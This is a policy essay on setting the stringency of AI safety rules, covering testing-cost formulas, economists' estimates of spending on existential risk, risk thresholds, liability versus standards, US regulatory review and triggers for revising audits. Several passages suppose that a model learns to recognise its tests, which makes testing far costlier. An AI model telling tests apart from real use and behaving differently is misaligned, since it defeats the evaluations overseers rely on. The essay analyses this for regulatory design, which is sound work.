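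The result depends on the shape of the cost curve. If each tenfold cut in risk cost $1 million, the best limit for a $10 billion failure would be about 4 in 100,000. For a $1 trillion failure, the best limit would be a hundred times stricter, and meeting it would cost only $2 million more. Costs rise more steeply under the rule of three, so a regulator should respond to higher stakes partly by spending more and partly by accepting more expected harm.

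### When testing lowers the risk

The formula's most serious omission is that a test reduces risk only if the developer repairs a model that fails, or someone blocks its launch. The formula also uses p, an upper bound, as if it were the actual risk.

Suppose a regulator believes that 90 percent of models almost never fail and the other 10 percent fail one time in 100. Without tests, the expected harm is $10 million. Running 300 tests costs $30,000 and has a 95 percent chance of exposing a bad model. The tests reduce expected harm by $9.5 million if the developer fixes or withholds a model they expose, but by nothing if the developer launches it anyway.

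The best number of tests in this example is about 690, which would almost certainly catch any bad model. They cost $69,000, one twenty-fifth of what the square-root formula recommends. If the bad models failed only once in 10,000 times, a $100 test would remove $10 of expected harm, so no testing would be worthwhile. The right amount of testing therefore depends on what the regulator believed beforehand, which is little more than a guess for a new kind of model.

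The formula also leaves out the value of products that are delayed or never released. It assumes that k is constant, although k rises if the model learns to recognise tests.

### How much economists would spend

Some economists have asked how much a whole society should spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models people who face a single chance of extinction at the end of a period and can lower it by giving up some consumption now. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

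s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption, based on the $10 million per life that US agencies use. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

The full model gives larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

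| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be eliminated | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the avoidable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is lower than in the baseline, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

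Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly when the risk was small and money did little to lower it. Of these figures, only the last row of the table gives any weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

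*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even if the risk is near the low end of AI experts' estimates.

These results give little guidance on how strict a particular rule should be. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, and Jones draws the figure from a range between useless and almost perfect. Assurance is also only part of that spending, which includes research and safeguards. Five percent of American GDP is about $1.4 trillion a year, far more than the few people who can do this work could use at present.

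The models do show that the direct cost of assurance matters little if extinction is a real possibility. Continuous oversight of ten developers for ten years would cost about $4.1 billion at the earlier estimate. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the oversight would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by slightly more than 1 in a million. But almost any measure passes that test if its supporters claim such a tiny effect, so the test cannot help a regulator choose between a yearly audit and continuous oversight.

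Whether to develop the technology at all is a separate question. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who value extra consumption highly even when they are rich would accept a 33 percent chance. With more typical risk aversion, the figure falls to 2 percent or less. It rises to about 25 percent if AI also halves ordinary mortality, because people are then weighing one risk of death against another. To get an acceptable level of risk from this model, a regulator would first have to decide how much people value consumption and longer lives.

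### Slowing adoption while learning

A rule can also limit how quickly people start using a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will happen, so waiting to switch has value.

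In the paper's example, the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one. The initial chance that it is disastrous is 20 percent, in which case the disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 percent. By the paper's formula, only about 3 percent of industries should have adopted the technology by then, and just over three-quarters after 40 years.

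If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. A better technology should spread more slowly in this case because its harm grows with its abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large future benefits. A better technology should spread faster in industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

In this model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax on each industry equal to the expected harm it ignores would correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of the damage to set it. A simpler policy lets low-risk industries use the technology immediately and keeps it out of the riskiest ones until a set date. This supports rules that vary with how an AI model is used, as well as with the developer's size.

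The timings depend heavily on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology, and so learns as much by waiting as by trying it. If people find problems mainly through use, society may learn more from a few closely watched early uses than from a delay. The model also starts with nobody using the technology, which is no longer true of AI.

### Setting a level or setting a price

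The calculations so far need a cost curve that regulators do not know well. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator who is uncertain about costs should fix how much firms must do or charge them for doing less. Under a charge, a firm will keep improving until the next step costs more than the charge it would avoid. If costs turn out higher than expected, a fixed level makes the firm overspend, while a charge lets it stop too early.

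The better choice depends on two slopes. Let b be the amount by which marginal benefit falls with each further step of assurance, c the amount by which marginal cost rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. The advantage of a charge over a fixed level is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²).

A charge is better when c is larger than b. In the example below, the regulator expects marginal cost and marginal benefit to both equal $10 million at level 4. Every step actually costs $4 million more than expected, so the best level is 3.2.

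| | Harm rises steeply (b = $4 million, c = $1 million) | Cost rises steeply (b = $1 million, c = $4 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the rule fixes level 4 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Level firms choose under a $10 million charge | 0 | 3 |
| Loss under the charge | $25.6 million | $0.1 million |

In the left column, firms respond to the unexpected cost by dropping all assurance, in the case where going without it does the most harm. In the right column, the charge brings firms close to the best level of assurance, and a fixed rule wastes money.

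A safety standard fixes the level of risk, while a fee on risk, or liability for damage, puts a price on it. The square-root example favours a price, because expected harm rises in a straight line with p, while testing costs rise steeply as p falls. A developer that had to pay H times p would choose p = √(k/H), even if the regulator misjudged k.

Suppose the model recognises 99 percent of its tests, which raises k from $300 to $30,000. Meeting a fixed limit of 1.7 in 10,000 would then cost $173 million in testing. A developer facing the charge would stop testing at 1.7 in 1,000, where testing and expected harm together come to $35 million.

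A charge is hard to apply in practice because the regulator must measure p to bill a developer for its risk, and measuring p is the expensive part. Liability avoids this problem because courts act only after harm occurs, but a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer that has $2 billion in assets and could cause a $10 billion accident would choose a risk 2.2 times the best level. Liability also could not be enforced after an extinction.

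Standards also have an advantage when costs and benefits rise together, as Robert Stavins showed in 1996. A more capable model may well be both harder to test and more dangerous. A charge would then lead its developer to do less testing when more is needed.

A standard is therefore the safer choice for failures whose damage could spread and become irreparable, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Liability suits frequent, limited harms that courts can trace and developers can pay for. A regulator can combine the two by setting a minimum standard and leaving developers liable for damage even if they meet it.

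### Catastrophes without a known maximum

The square-root formula needs a value for H, but the largest possible loss may dominate the calculation. This can happen when the distribution of losses has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a loss falls only slowly as the loss gets larger. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) made this argument about global warming.

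The numbers in the table below are invented. The yearly chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion is 1 percent in every column, but the columns differ in how much the chance falls with each tenfold increase in the loss.

| Size of accident | Expected yearly loss if the chance falls 100-fold | If it falls tenfold | If it falls about threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 billion | $18 million | $23 million | $22 million |
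| $10–100 billion | $1.8 million | $23 million | $68 million |
| $100 billion–1 trillion | $0.2 million | $23 million | $216 million |
| $1–10 trillion | $0.02 million | $23 million | $684 million |

In the second column, an analyst can ignore the largest accidents. In the other two, each further row adds at least as much to the total as the row before it, so the total has no limit unless there is a limit on the size of a loss. Regulators cannot learn from experience in time which column is right, because an accident above $10 billion would happen about once every 10,000, 1,000 or 300 years, depending on the column.

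Weitzman added that people with very little left value each remaining dollar more. Together with a fat tail, this can make the expected loss infinite, which would imply that society should give up nearly everything to avoid a small chance of disaster. He took this conclusion as a warning rather than literal advice. The warning was that the result depends on how an analyst treats the worst outcomes, which is usually an arbitrary choice.

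William Nordhaus replied that the infinity comes from assuming that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if it does, since they spend only modest sums to protect the planet from asteroids. Robert Pindyck pointed out that if the loss is capped, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Martin and Pindyck later added that several catastrophes compete for the same money, so a society that spent everything on one would have nothing left for the others.

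The replies make the expected loss finite but leave much of the difficulty. In the last column, raising the ceiling from $1 trillion to $10 trillion more than triples the expected loss, and nobody knows the ceiling for AI. A strict rule could also cause extreme losses by delaying cures for common diseases.

Some critics conclude that governments should not base policy on such uncertain risks. A Lawfare article argues in response that regulators in other fields have often lacked exact probabilities, and that waiting for precise numbers is an extreme position. This is a persuasive case for having some rule, but it does not help regulators decide how strict the rule should be.

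### Fixed limits on risk

Regulators can avoid putting a value on catastrophes by setting a limit on risk and requiring developers to stay below it. Many industries have such limits. The figures below for aviation and British nuclear power come from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and the others come from *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

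| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Aircraft: failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear plant: death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| American nuclear plant: core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| French nuclear plant: core damage | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| American space launch: death or injury of the most exposed member of the public | 1 in 1 million per launch |

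The AI Futures Project has proposed capping existential risk at 1 percent a month. That is more than a thousand times looser than Britain's upper limit for a nuclear plant, although the harm would be far worse. The cap's supporters presumably chose a number that companies might meet, whereas the nuclear limits apply to a mature technology.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires extra safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled, because they concern the harm itself, but harder to check reliably. They recommend that companies use a risk threshold to choose a capability threshold, and then base most decisions on the capability threshold.

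In an invented example, a regulator accepts at most ten expected deaths a year from a model's help with biological weapons. Twenty groups a year try to make such a weapon, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.005 percentage points. No study could detect such a small change directly. But if a group that succeeds in the laboratory has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of completing the remaining steps, the limit corresponds to a rise of ten percentage points in each group's chance of success in the laboratory.

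At the earlier study's cost per volunteer, detecting that rise would take about 620 people and $4 million. If the remaining steps succeed one time in 200, the threshold falls to one percentage point, and a study would need about 62,000 volunteers and cost nearly $400 million. A tenfold error in estimating the success rate of those steps, which nobody can observe, therefore changes the cost of assurance a hundredfold.

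Later work suggests that few companies have done such calculations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Companies often compare a model's risk with a baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. The same model could therefore pass at one company and fail at another.

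*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, the thresholds start from expected harm and take account of how a company releases the model. For AI that automates AI research, they use the observed speed of AI progress, which is easier to measure, but a regulator would detect an acceleration only after it had begun.

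Choosing a threshold is a political decision as well as a technical one. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts to respond to 98 statements. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different types of threshold.

### Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law requires employers to do more than balance costs against benefits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The burden of proof is on the employer. For nuclear plants, this test applies to risks between the two limits in the table above. Operators generally cannot use cost to justify a risk over the upper limit, and regulators usually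 ask for little further reduction in risks below the lower one.

"Gross" has no fixed definition. Britain's Health and Safety Executive told the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant that costs could reasonably be up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and up to ten times for high risks. If g is this factor, the best limit in the testing example becomes p = √(k/(gH)). A factor of ten makes the limit 3.2 times stricter and raises spending by the same multiple.

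The next table compares this rule with the alternatives for a $10 billion failure. The last column uses the higher value of k, which applies to a model that recognises 99 percent of its tests.

| Rule | Testing cost if k = $300 | Testing cost if k = $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost equals marginal benefit | $1.7 million | $17 million |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | $5.5 million | $55 million |
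| Fixed limit of 1 in 1 million | $300 million | $30 billion |

If testing becomes a hundred times more expensive, so does meeting the fixed limit, and the rule becomes a ban unless the developer finds another kind of evidence. The other rules allow more risk instead. A ban may be right if failure could end civilisation, but it is probably a mistake for an accident with a known maximum cost.

The gross disproportion rule suits AI in one respect, because developers know more than regulators about what a safeguard would cost, and the rule makes them prove that it is too expensive. But courts and inspectors usually start from accepted good practice, and AI has little of that yet. A developer could also exaggerate costs, so the regulator would need records of what similar measures cost elsewhere. A fixed upper limit on risk, with a duty to reduce it further wherever that is affordable, seems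 better than either rule alone.

### What federal review can do to a strict rule

American federal agencies must usually compare costs and benefits before they issue a major rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the analysis and can ask for changes. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during this review, often for political reasons. OIRA can weaken a strict rule if the analysis is detailed enough to show that a cheaper version would do nearly as well, but it has less evidence to justify changes when the analysis is vague.

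Instead of putting a number on every benefit, an agency can calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. Continuous oversight of ten developers costs about $411 million a year, so it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by about 0.4 percentage points. Cass Sunstein, who once headed OIRA, has suggested that courts would uphold a rule costing $600 million to prevent financial crises even if the agency gave no figure for its benefits.

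Several changes since 2024 have made a strict rule harder to issue:

- In June 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright*. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so an agency needs clear authority from Congress to require, for example, permission before training.
- In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to offset the costs of each new rule by removing costs from at least ten old ones. Benefits do not count towards the offset. The order exempts rules on national security, which might cover some AI rules.
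- The same order restored the 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, with discount rates of 3 and 7 percent instead of 2. Preventing $1 billion of harm in 20 years is worth $673 million today at 2 percent but only $258 million at 7 percent.
- In February 2025 another order extended OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Courts can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", though agencies normally survive this test if they reasonably explain each choice. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the EPA had chosen pollution controls for 23 states by looking for the point beyond which further cuts became much less cost-effective. Lower courts then blocked the plan's basis in many of those states, and the Supreme Court put the rule on hold because the agency had probably not explained why the same level of control was right for the states that remained. An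 AI regulator who changes the coverage threshold late in the process should therefore recalculate the level of stringency too.

Federal review does not apply to laws that Congress or the states pass, so it cannot weaken the audit duty in the Illinois act or stop Congress from writing a risk limit into law. Congress can even forbid an agency to consider costs, and the Supreme Court found in 2001 that Congress had done so for national air quality standards. Legislators who want a strict level can protect it by stating it in the statute, though changing the level then requires another law.

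### Revising the level

A regulator who knows little about costs and benefits will probably set the first level of strictness wrong. The economist Joshua Gans finds that the best approach to a risky technology depends on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits, and he recommends flexible rules. But nuclear builders paid heavily when requirements changed during construction, so an AI regulator should publish the next level, and the conditions that would trigger it, along with the first.

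A yearly audit is a reasonable starting level for developers above the coverage line. At the prices given earlier, it adds $3.6 million per developer, which is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by at least 0.036 percentage points. Continuous oversight adds another $37 million, so to be worthwhile it has to lower the chance by at least a further 0.37 points. A regulator can find out whether it does by piloting it at two or three leading developers.

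The regulator should then collect the following data from the first year:

- hours, fees and days of delay for each audit;
- serious problems found, and whether the developer already knew about them;
- what the developer did about each problem;
- problems that came to light after a clean audit;
- minor failures and near misses.

Minor failures matter because major ones are too rare for a regulator to learn much from them in a year. Suppose the regulator thinks the level is equally likely to be adequate, with one major accident per 500 developer-years, or too low, with one per 50. If ten developers go a year without a major accident, the chance that the level is too low falls only from 50 to 46 percent. If the regulator instead counts near misses that are ten times as common in both cases, a year without one lowers the chance to 14 percent.

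When an auditor finds nothing, the model may be safe or the auditor may be careless. The regulator can distinguish the two by having someone plant known flaws in a test copy of the system. An auditor who finds all 30 of 30 planted flaws probably misses fewer than one in ten flaws of that kind.

The table sets out possible triggers. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to adjust them after the first reviews.

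| Signal | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a capability threshold for serious harm | The old level no longer fits | Move that developer up a level before wider release |
| Outsiders find two serious problems within a year of clean audits | Level too low, or poor auditing | Test the auditors with planted flaws, then tighten if they pass |
| Developers launch models without fixing what auditors found | Testing is not lowering risk | Make launch depend on repairs |
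| Three years of audits find nothing new, and auditors catch planted flaws | Level may be too high | Audit every two years, but keep checks on new releases |
| Costs are more than three times the forecast | Level or method may be too expensive | Allow a cheaper method with equal evidence |
| Many developers stop just below the coverage line | The step in duties is too large | Phase the duties in |

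A regulator should tighten the rule faster than it loosens it, because an accident may be irreversible, while a developer can usually recover from a few months of unnecessary audits. It could schedule a review every year and hold an extra one within 30 days of a serious incident or a new dangerous capability. It would loosen the rule only after at least two scheduled reviews in a row supported doing so. In the United States, an agency should write these triggers into the original rule, since a later amendment would have to go through the whole regulatory review again. It could include automatability triggers as well.

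At each review, the regulator can compare how much audits and continuous oversight cost for each serious problem they reveal. Suppose audits of seven developers add $25 million a year to the cost of publication and reveal ten serious problems that the developers had missed. Pilots of continuous oversight at three of those developers add $111 million and reveal four more. The audits cost $2.5 million per problem and the pilots about $28 million. Continuous oversight is then worth extending if leaving one of those additional problems unfixed would cause more than $28 million of expected harm.
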